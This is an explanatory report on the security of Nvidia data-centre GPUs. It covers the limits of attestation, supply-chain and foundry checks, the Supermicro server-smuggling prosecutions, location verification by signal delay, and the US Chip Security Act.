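Even when the CPU and GPU are genuine and unmodified, the customer can be connected to the wrong machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects web traffic. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection. With all seven, an attacker could let the customer check a genuine server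 and then receive the customer's data on another. Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp was among those affected. The IETF, which sets internet standards, is now using mathematical proofs to check its own design for attested connections.

### What a valid report cannot establish

If none of these attacks has taken place and every check succeeds, the customer can conclude that a chip holding a key certified by Nvidia started with firmware that Nvidia approved. Whether that makes the GPU safe depends on three further assumptions.

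Attestation cannot prove that a GPU has no hidden backdoor or hardware trojan. Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and decides what to revoke. If Nvidia had put a backdoor in the firmware, the reference values would include it and the firmware would still match. Running the verifier locally would not help, because it would use the same values. Attestation would also miss a trojan in the circuits, whoever put it there, because the GPU hashes its firmware and cannot measure its own transistors. Attestation therefore cannot settle a dispute between Nvidia and a government that suspects it of hiding something.

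Attestation also assumes that the approved firmware has no serious flaws. At a conference in September 2026, Krohn (2026) presented *FACEB13D exploit*, which describes how to remove the restrictions on the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card based on the A100's chip. He used a flaw in Nvidia's own firmware to unlock 64 gigabytes of memory on a card sold with 8 or 10. The card predates GPU confidential computing, so he did not defeat attestation, but a newer GPU with a comparable flaw would still report the correct hash for its flawed firmware.

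Attestation also assumes that the keys stay secret, and the harm from a leak depends on which key is stolen. A thief with one GPU's key could impersonate that GPU until Nvidia found out and revoked its certificate. A thief with the key that Nvidia uses to certify new GPUs could create any number of false identities. Revoking that key's certificate would invalidate the false identities, but every genuine GPU certified with the key would also fail attestation until Nvidia found a way to certify it again.

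## How are factories, shipments and deliveries checked?

Attestation cannot reveal a malicious circuit, an extra part on the board or a server that went to the wrong country. To guard against these, buyers and governments vet factories, ask for lists of parts, inspect deliveries and forbid purchases from certain companies. Many of these checks examine only paperwork and labels, and in 2026 US prosecutors described how smugglers had falsified both.

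### Accredited foundries

The strictest control on fabrication is to use only factories that the government has vetted. The US Department of Defense started its Trusted Foundry programme in 2004 with IBM. One of its agencies, the Defense Microelectronics Activity, now accredits companies for each step from design and mask-making to packaging and testing. An accredited company must use security-cleared staff, keep records of who handled each chip and protect the work against tampering. These rules make it harder to edit a mask or alter a transistor's dopants, but they don't protect against a trojan that was already in the design.

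Pentagon policy requires accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for military use. It does not cover a commercial GPU, even one that the military buys.

No accredited foundry could make a current Nvidia data-centre GPU. IBM transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing processes finer than 12 nanometres. Blackwell needs TSMC's 4-nanometre process, and Rubin needs its 3-nanometre process. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars and must make huge numbers of chips to pay for itself, but the US military buys perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the world's chips. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips securely for defence, but Nvidia does not name Intel among its foundries.

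Pentagon officials began to favour "quantifiable assurance" around 2020 because accreditation had kept the military from using the newest manufacturing processes. The buyer accepts an ordinary commercial factory and looks for evidence of tampering in manufacturing data and in the chips themselves. However, photographing all of a GPU's circuits to check for tampering would take years with published methods.

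### Hiding the design from the factory

Two techniques are meant to make an untrusted foundry safe to use by withholding something it needs. Neither is standard for commercial processors, and there is no public sign that Nvidia uses either for its GPUs.

In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted factory adds the upper layers. The foundry's staff can see millions of gates but not all the connections between them, so they should find it hard to tell which gates check a program's privileges. However, design software places connected gates close together to keep wires short. In 2013 Jeyavijayan Rajendran, Ozgur Sinanoglu and Ramesh Karri used this pattern to guess the missing wires and got 96 percent of them right on a set of small test circuits. At that rate, about 40 of 1,000 guesses would be wrong. Those errors would spoil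 a pirated copy of the chip, but someone planting a trojan needs to identify only the few gates it will attach to.

Designers can scramble the placement of components to mislead the attacker, but this lengthens the wires and slows the chip. Making a GPU this way would also require TSMC to release unfinished wafers to a second factory that could continue processing them without ruining them.

**Logic locking** withholds a secret key from the foundry. The designer adds gates that each depend on one bit of the key. A typical gate passes its input through unchanged if the bit is right and flips it if the bit is wrong, so the chip produces wrong results until the designer loads the key after manufacture. A foundry without the key could not sell working copies and would have trouble understanding the circuit well enough to alter it usefully.

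Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik showed in 2015 how to recover such keys. Their attacker has the locked design and one working chip bought on the open market. The attack repeats a short cycle:

1. A program searches for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs.
2. The attacker gives that input to the working chip and notes the answer.
3. The program discards every key that would have given a different answer.
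4. When no input can separate the remaining keys, any of them will unlock the chip.

A 64-bit key has too many possible values to try one by one, but if each answer eliminates half of the remaining values, 64 answers are enough. The researchers tried the attack on 441 locked circuits, covering six published locking methods, and unlocked 418.

Later schemes made each answer eliminate only one wrong key, so the attack would take far too long. But a chip with a wrong key then makes a mistake on only one input out of a huge number, so it works almost perfectly, which defeats the purpose of locking it. Attackers also learned to find the extra circuitry in the layout and cut it out. Other researchers used a laser to read the key through the back of a chip as the chip loaded it.

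The 2015 attack needs a working chip, so a foundry could not use it on the first batch of a new design, although it could alter later batches. The attack also usually needs the chip's test circuits to set and read internal values, and the designer can block access to those circuits. Logic locking may therefore delay tampering by a foundry, but a buyer should not rely on it to prevent tampering.

### What production in Arizona changes

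TSMC's plant in Arizona makes the silicon for some Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia and TSMC presented its first Blackwell wafer in October 2025. The plant had no CoWoS packaging at that time, so all of its Blackwell wafers had to go to Taiwan to be cut up and joined to HBM, which came mostly from South Korea. A GPU with silicon made in Arizona could therefore cross the Pacific twice before it reached an American server. Amkor broke ground on a packaging plant in Arizona in October 2025 and expected to begin production in early 2028. TSMC did not plan to start 3-nanometre production in Arizona until 2027, so Rubin's processors come from Taiwan.

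Domestic fabrication mainly protects supply. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped work in Taiwan, a plant in Arizona could continue making wafers, though it would currently have few places to send them for packaging. Domestic fabrication also puts the factory's staff within reach of American courts and investigators. The chips could still be tampered with, so they still need to be inspected. Their design and the contractors who supply circuit blocks are the same, and a dishonest engineer could work at either plant.

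### Lists of parts and checks on delivery

A hardware bill of materials lists the components in a product, along with who made them and where. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published a common format in 2023 so that buyers could compare lists from different suppliers. If a memory maker turns out to have sold counterfeit chips, an operator can use these lists to find the affected servers quickly. But a list only describes what the maker meant to build, so somebody still has to compare it with photographs or X-rays of the actual board to find an implant.

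The standards agency NIST gives broader advice in SP 800-161, its guide to managing supply-chain risk. It tells organisations to vet suppliers, record where equipment came from, inspect it for tampering and dispose of it safely. The guide's effect depends on how carefully each organisation follows it. In December 2020 the US Government Accountability Office reported on how 23 civilian agencies were managing these risks for computer equipment. None had fully adopted all seven of the basic practices it looked for, and 14 had adopted none.

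NIST's SP 1800-34, finished in 2022, is more concrete. It demonstrates how to check that a computer is the one that left the factory:

1. The manufacturer records the machine's components and their serial numbers in a digital certificate and signs it.
2. The certificate is tied to a key inside the computer's Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip.
3. When the computer arrives, the buyer's software asks the components to identify themselves and compares the answers with the certificate.
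4. The buyer can repeat the comparison throughout the computer's life.

This check would detect a memory module that a thief had swapped for a cheaper one in a warehouse. It would also expose an empty replica, which has no security chip to respond. It would probably miss an implant like the one in the NSA's catalogue, which did not need to identify itself. A replacement part that reports a copied serial number could also pass, unless the original holds its own secret key.

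### Standards and reviews for firmware

SP 800-193, NIST's 2018 guideline on protecting firmware from attack, recommends that a computer accept only authorised updates, detect corrupted firmware when it starts, and restore a clean copy. A server that did all of this would have erased the harmless change Eclypsium left in a machine rented from IBM, if the firmware no longer matched its signature. Supermicro advertises many boards as compliant with the guideline, but in 2025 Binarly found a way past the root of trust on one of the company's boards. A programming error can still break the protection on a board designed to comply.

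An outside review of the code may find such errors. The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre operators share hardware designs, started a review programme called S.A.F.E. with Microsoft and Google in 2023. A manufacturer gives its source code to an approved security company, which looks for flaws and checks the repairs. The reviewer publishes a short signed report that includes a hash of the firmware it examined. An operator can compare that hash with the one in a device's attestation report to check whether someone other than the maker has reviewed the code.

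Reviewing the firmware's source code partly answers the objection that attestation depends on trusting the maker, because a deliberate backdoor would also have to get past the reviewer. However, the maker pays for the review and agrees its scope, each new firmware version has to be reviewed again, and reading source code reveals nothing about the circuits.

### Bans on named chipmakers

Section 5949 of the US defence act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics for critical systems if the electronics contain chips from three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It takes effect in December 2027. Section 889 of the 2019 act already bans equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three makers of cameras and radios.

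The main parts of an Nvidia GPU come from companies the ban doesn't cover, but a GPU server also contains ordinary memory, storage drives and dozens of small controllers, and a contractor has to find out who made them all. The law lets the contractor rely on its suppliers' certificates and does not require an independent audit, so a supplier who lies has a fair chance of going unnoticed. The ban also goes by manufacturer, so it would exclude a sound YMTC chip but not a tampered Samsung one.

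| Check | Who has to comply | What it could stop or catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited foundry | Suppliers of chips custom-made for the US military | Edited masks, altered materials | A trojan already in the design |
| Hardware bill of materials | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | A substituted or banned part | A change inside a listed part |
| SP 800-161 | US federal agencies | Counterfeits and unreliable suppliers | Anything the agency does not inspect |
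| SP 1800-34 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | A component swapped in transit | A part that does not identify itself |
| SP 800-193 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Altered firmware | Malicious firmware with a valid signature |
| Open Compute Project review | Makers whose customers demand it | Flaws and backdoors in the reviewed code | Anything outside the code |
| Section 5949 | Federal agencies and their contractors, from December 2027 | Chips from three named companies | Tampering with anyone else's chips |

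### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The most detailed public account of a failed inspection comes from a smuggling case. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia GPUs to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant, according to its statement, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

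The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an alleged scheme to send servers to China. According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang had executives at a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, and false documents named the company as the final user. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to that company. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

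The Justice Department says technology worth at least $510 million was diverted over a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often put the diversion at $2.5 billion, but that is the approximate value of all the servers the company bought in 2024 and 2025.

Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, held back shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for all its servers.

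An auditor would still expect to see the servers. Prosecutors say the group filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of dummies, which were non-working replicas. Supermicro's auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025, and some of the same dummies were on display again for a US Commerce Department inspection in December. Before the December visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back in Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the two brokers. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer.

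The Justice Department describes the December display as an attempt to pass the inspection and leaves open whether the officer believed it.

### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027. The plea is not a finding against the others charged, who are presumed innocent, and Liaw denies the charges.

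On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) links the scheme to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the Justice Department statement covered in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

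| Defendant | Alleged role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | Directed the orders and got shipment holds lifted | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Chang | Directed orders and managed the audits | At large |
| Sun | Broker who prepared dummy servers | Pleaded guilty; awaiting sentence |
| Shao | Placed orders for Megaspeed and Chinese customers | Fugitive |

The export conspiracy charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the original smuggling and fraud charges up to five years each. Rubenfeld (2026) explains in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that in June the court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 after Supermicro received a grand jury subpoena that might produce evidence useful to his defence. Fortune (2026) reports that Supermicro has since dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development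 for breaking its policies. Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### Orders that did not get through

In a second American case, a check apparently worked. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, that three men placed in October 2023 in the name of a company in Thailand. Of these servers, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for China. One of the men, Tommy Shad English, signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million towards the order.

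The plan began to fail when the server company raised its compliance review and English asked it to copy his two partners on the email. The company noticed that one partner's business was in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. The chipmaker then tried and failed to confirm who would use the chips in Thailand. Neither that sale nor a second one, for 500 servers, went ahead. All three men are presumed innocent. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* matched the model number on a purchase order to a Supermicro server, so the seller was probably Supermicro.

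At that order's average price of about $227,000, the $510 million of servers in the New York case would be roughly 2,250 machines. If the charges are true, the seller could lose track of so many because some of its own people were helping the buyer. In the Georgia case, no insiders were helping the buyer, and the seller's staff asked whether the customer was real before anything left the warehouse.

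In a third case involving insiders, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two former Supermicro employees, over alleged illegal exports to China of servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs. According to PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and another 56 never left Taiwan. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the GPUs.

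That case also shows a gap in the rules, which require staff to visit a customer who orders more than eight high-end AI servers. One group of eight went to China through Japan and Hong Kong, via a company that some of the defendants had set up. If those eight were a single order, it was one server too small to require a visit. It is not publicly known whether the defendants chose the number for that reason.

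### Why a serial number is weak evidence

Someone can move a serial-number sticker from a real server to a dummy. An inspector who finds that 2,000 labels all match the list has therefore confirmed that the labels are in the warehouse, but not that the servers are. Checking more labels adds almost nothing, because whoever prepared the dummies will have labelled all of them to match.

The inspector would have learned more by switching on one machine. A non-working replica cannot start, and a genuine recent GPU can prove its identity by attestation. The inspector would need to connect directly to the machine to rule out the kind of relay used in TEE.fail. The inspector should also choose the machines at random, because an owner who picked them could leave out the dummies. If one server in ten is a dummy, 30 random tests have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

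Even this would only show that the servers were there that day. The owner could ship them elsewhere the following week, which is why the US government has become interested in software that reports a chip's location.

### Evidence that the checks catch tampering

No published study measures how often supply-chain checks catch malicious changes to GPUs or servers. The documented successes mostly concern counterfeits and smuggling, and checks have missed some of those cases too. Between 2014 and 2022, US customs officers seized about 180 shipments of fake Cisco equipment bound for companies run by Onur Aksoy, a Florida dealer. He kept trading for years, and some of his fakes reached military systems before a court sent him to prison in 2024. In another case, a company learned that it had two counterfeit Cisco switches only when a software update stopped them working.

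Most known cases of tampering were not discovered through these checks. The public learned of the NSA's interceptions from a leaked document, and the malware in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's servers was noticed because it wiped disks. Supermicro's outside investigators found no implants on the boards they tested in 2018, but they would probably have found none even if a small share of boards had them.

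Testing a random sample works well for catching mass-produced dummies, but its main weakness is that it can easily miss rare tampering. If a spy agency altered one server in 10,000, a buyer would have to examine about 30,000 servers thoroughly to have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. Customers who expect to be targets are therefore better off inspecting every machine they receive, at least by comparing its parts and firmware with signed records from the factory.

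## Can Nvidia's chips be tracked or switched off remotely?

Operators can already run software that estimates where an Nvidia data-centre GPU is. Nobody has publicly shown that Nvidia or the US government can switch one off remotely, and Nvidia says its chips have no such function. China's government questioned this in July 2025, while American lawmakers were proposing to require location checks on exported chips.

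### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a Hopper-generation GPU that Nvidia slowed down so that US export rules would allow its sale in China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged vulnerabilities and backdoors in the chip and to submit supporting documents.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's statement in English. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were "already mature".

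The statement included no technical evidence, such as a suspicious circuit, a piece of firmware or a recording of network traffic. Even if Nvidia could build a remote shutdown function, as the unnamed experts said, that would not show that the H20 had one. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the fines that might have followed were small, up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company. A formal cybersecurity review was a bigger threat. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after the review began, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using Micron's chips.

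The regulator does not appear to have published a technical finding about the H20 since then. But in August 2025 Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September they told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November they reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

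In January 2026 China eased the policy, letting three of its largest private technology companies buy the H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

A wish to promote Chinese chipmakers would explain these decisions at least as well as a belief in a backdoor. The H200 and the H20 belong to the same generation, so a shutdown function in one would probably be in the other too. The government may have thought the risk acceptable for private companies but not for the state.

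### Tracking, disabling and secret access

The Chinese statement mentioned tracking, remote shutdown and backdoors together, but the three differ in what they can do and whether the chip's owner knows about them.

| Function | What it lets someone do | Does the owner know? | Public evidence of it in Nvidia's GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed location check | Estimate where the GPU is | Yes | Yes, using software on the server |
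| Remote disabling function, or kill switch | Stop the GPU from working | Possibly | None |
| Secret backdoor | Read data or take control | No | None |

A location check does not need access to the data on a GPU or the ability to stop it, but a designer could combine the check with a kill switch. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, originally wanted something similar. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. If such a chip's licence needed regular renewal, the issuer could disable the chip by letting the licence expire, without sending a shutdown command.

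Nvidia's denials also do not cover firmware updates. Its GPUs accept firmware that it has signed, so it could in principle write an update that makes them stop working. It imposed a milder restriction in 2021, when it sold the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limit that roughly halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The driver, the firmware and the chip enforced the limit together. Nvidia announced the limit, then accidentally released a test driver that removed it.

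An update is not a remote switch, because the owner has to install it. Owners who refuse updates keep control of their GPUs but go without fixes for security flaws. Most makers of computer equipment have the same power over their customers.

### Nvidia's Clipper chip argument

Nvidia's longer reply to its critics was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects proposals to build such functions into GPUs, arguing that criminals and hostile governments would find and exploit them. Nvidia says a hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw beyond the owner's control, and compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

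Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. Each call included a block of data that identified the key. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge this block by trying at most 65,536 values, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. With a forged block, the call was still encrypted, but investigators could not decrypt it.

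Clipper supports part of Nvidia's argument, because the government's access system contained a serious mistake and few customers wanted the chip. But Blaze's attack blocked the government's access without letting criminals in. A later case from Greece is better evidence that intruders can exploit built-in access. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly switched on the police wiretapping functions in Vodafone's telephone exchanges and tapped more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

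Both examples concern systems for reading private communications. They are a strong argument against a secret backdoor and a fairly good one against a kill switch, which an intruder could use to shut down thousands of GPUs at once. They are much less relevant to a location check that the owner knows about.

Nvidia itself draws this distinction. Its statement defends optional monitoring software that works with the user's "knowledge and consent".

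### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software of this kind, now called Fleet Intelligence. An operator installs a small program on each server, which sends information such as power use, temperature and errors to an online dashboard. The service can estimate a GPU's location from information about the server and signal delay. Nvidia said the program could only read data and could not change a GPU's settings.

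Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (specialist companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI) outside the United States. Nvidia says customers can use the software to prove the identity and location of their products when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, audits them.

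Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at that point. This is a small share of Nvidia's sales, since it shipped several times as many AI chips to China alone in the first half of 2026. The new requirement also exempts companies that buy GPUs for their own use. The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case allegedly claimed, falsely, to be buying for its own use when it placed its orders.

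| Question | American operators, and foreign ones that are not neoclouds | Neoclouds outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator see what the software reports? | Yes, on the dashboard | Yes, on the dashboard |
| Can it refuse the software? | Yes, under the announced policy | Not without breaking Nvidia's requirement |
| Can it switch the software off? | Yes | Technically yes, because the program runs on the operator's own server |

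Nvidia did not say in its announcement what would happen to a neocloud that switched the software off. Nvidia could stop supplying the neocloud, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the GPUs would stop working.

The requirement weakens Nvidia's earlier argument a little, because the software is no longer optional for customers subject to it. But the software is disclosed and those customers can observe it, so it is very different from the hidden hardware that Nvidia condemned in its statement. A neocloud's own customers may not know that the software is there.

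### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server's reported location can suggest where its GPU is, but a dishonest operator can falsify it. Satellite navigation doesn't help much, because its signals are too weak to reach inside most data centres and are easy to fake. Signal delay is harder to fake, because no message can travel faster than light.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method with the help of Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The method uses "landmark" servers in known places, which send messages to a GPU and time its replies. The GPU signs each reply with its secret key, as it does in attestation, so another machine cannot answer for it.

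Suppose a GPU is meant to be in Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a message. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so the message and reply can have covered at most 2,000 kilometres in total, which puts the GPU within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a message there and its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

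In practice, replies take longer than this because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the GPU needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so they cannot make a GPU in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia.

A careful verifier would also allow for faster links. Radio signals, and light in newer hollow fibres, travel almost 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 kilometres.

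| Time until the reply arrives | Greatest distance by ordinary fibre | Greatest distance by the fastest possible link | Does it rule out Shenzhen, seen from Singapore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if no faster link exists |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

A slow reply does not show that a GPU is in China, because it may come from an honest operator in Malaysia with a bad connection. The method can clear a chip of suspicion, but locating a suspicious one requires several landmarks or a human inspector.

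Landmarks also have to be close to the chips they check. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to show that a GPU had not crossed the border. That may be impossible if the GPU takes several milliseconds to sign the reply.

IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is far less than the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using Google's ordinary cloud servers, so new landmarks may not be necessary.

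Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft. However, Alphabet controls those data centres, whereas an export check has to work when the operator may be trying to defeat it.

### How a smuggler could respond

The simplest way to avoid a location check is to disconnect the GPU from the internet. The landmark then receives no reply, but the same thing happens when a cable breaks or a machine is being repaired or stored. If 1 percent of 100,000 GPUs were out of contact on a given day, investigators would have 1,000 cases to explain. They could reasonably concentrate on large groups of GPUs that lost contact together and stayed offline for weeks.

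A more skilled smuggler could try to extract a GPU's secret key and use it on a computer near the landmark, which would reply in the GPU's place. This would be difficult because the key is inside the chip, and the smuggler would have to extract a key from every GPU separately. Nobody has publicly done this with an Nvidia GPU.

Delay checks could have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, but they would not help against a Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia over the internet, because the chips would be where they should be. Only the rental company's records could reveal who was using them.

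American officials have also reportedly hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they suspected would go to China. These trackers are added to the packaging or the server and are not part of the GPU's design, but they could still make foreign buyers suspicious of what else a shipment contains.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make checks for diversion a condition of exporting AI chips. Republican and Democratic members introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the original version would have required chipmakers to add location technology before export and given them 180 days to comply.

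Later versions are looser. In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, filed one as an amendment to the annual defence bill. U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered export, but the mechanism could take several forms:

- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another reliable one, that it still controls all the chips
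- location checks by signal delay, using a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable enough.

The amendment's second option is "attestations", which here means statements by a company, not the signed reports that a GPU produces. An exporter might therefore comply without any tracking on the chip, if the Commerce Department allowed it.

The amendment covers AI chips and servers for data centres outside the United States. It excludes GeForce cards and CPUs, and does not direct the Commerce Department to require physical changes to chips. The department could apply different rules to different regions and keep a record of each exported product's location and user. It could also waive the requirements if they overburdened American companies, but would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification.

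Commerce would have 210 days to report on the available methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into force. Stronger methods could follow, and the deadlines allow up to four years for the first of them.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises both the timetable and the inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced. A customer with enough warning can move chips, or bring in dummies, before the inspector arrives. The Supermicro case supports this objection, and the June amendment also uses the word "periodic".

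The committee version required reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June version requires them only as far as they are consistent with Commerce's recommendations. If the department recommended weak methods, the requirement would be weak too.

### Whether the Act includes a kill switch

The June text does not require a kill switch, or Foster's idea of chips that cannot start without a licence. Under its terms, nothing in the section directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

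The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This overstates the June wording, because a law that does not direct an official to do something does not necessarily forbid it. The same list also preserves the department's other enforcement powers, and the amendment tells Commerce to study methods that prevent "unauthorized use", a phrase that a determined official might read broadly.

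Congress could make the bill clearer by barring the Secretary from requiring any function that disables a chip remotely. The bill's supporters would give up little, since they say they do not want such a function, and foreign buyers would have a firmer assurance.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Chip Security Act had not become law by 9 December 2026. According to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March, and there had been no further action on the standalone bill as of June. Its supporters then tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

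Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to add three chip bills to the defence bill. A senior House Republican released the text of that bill, U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December. The bill includes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

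*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the result as new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and says the House could vote that week. The bill would then need to pass the Senate and be signed by the president. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the requirements had a good chance of becoming law, though negotiators may have changed the June wording.

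Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the same bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, which addresses the rental problem that a location check cannot solve.

### Supporters and opponents

Supporters of tracking point to the scale of smuggling. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) complains that nobody knows where exported chips go. BIS has few inspectors, and they could use software to decide which sites to visit first.

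The government's costs would be low. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would add work for ten full-time employees, costing $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The estimate leaves out most of what exporters would spend, because the office does not count conditions on an export licence as a new burden.

Supporters also argue that tracking could increase legal trade. If Commerce could confirm that chips had stayed in place, it might allow exports to countries it now considers too risky. The June amendment requires the department to recommend where it could relax the rules for chips with security mechanisms, but doesn't require it to relax any of them. Exporters would therefore take on the burden with no guarantee of looser rules.

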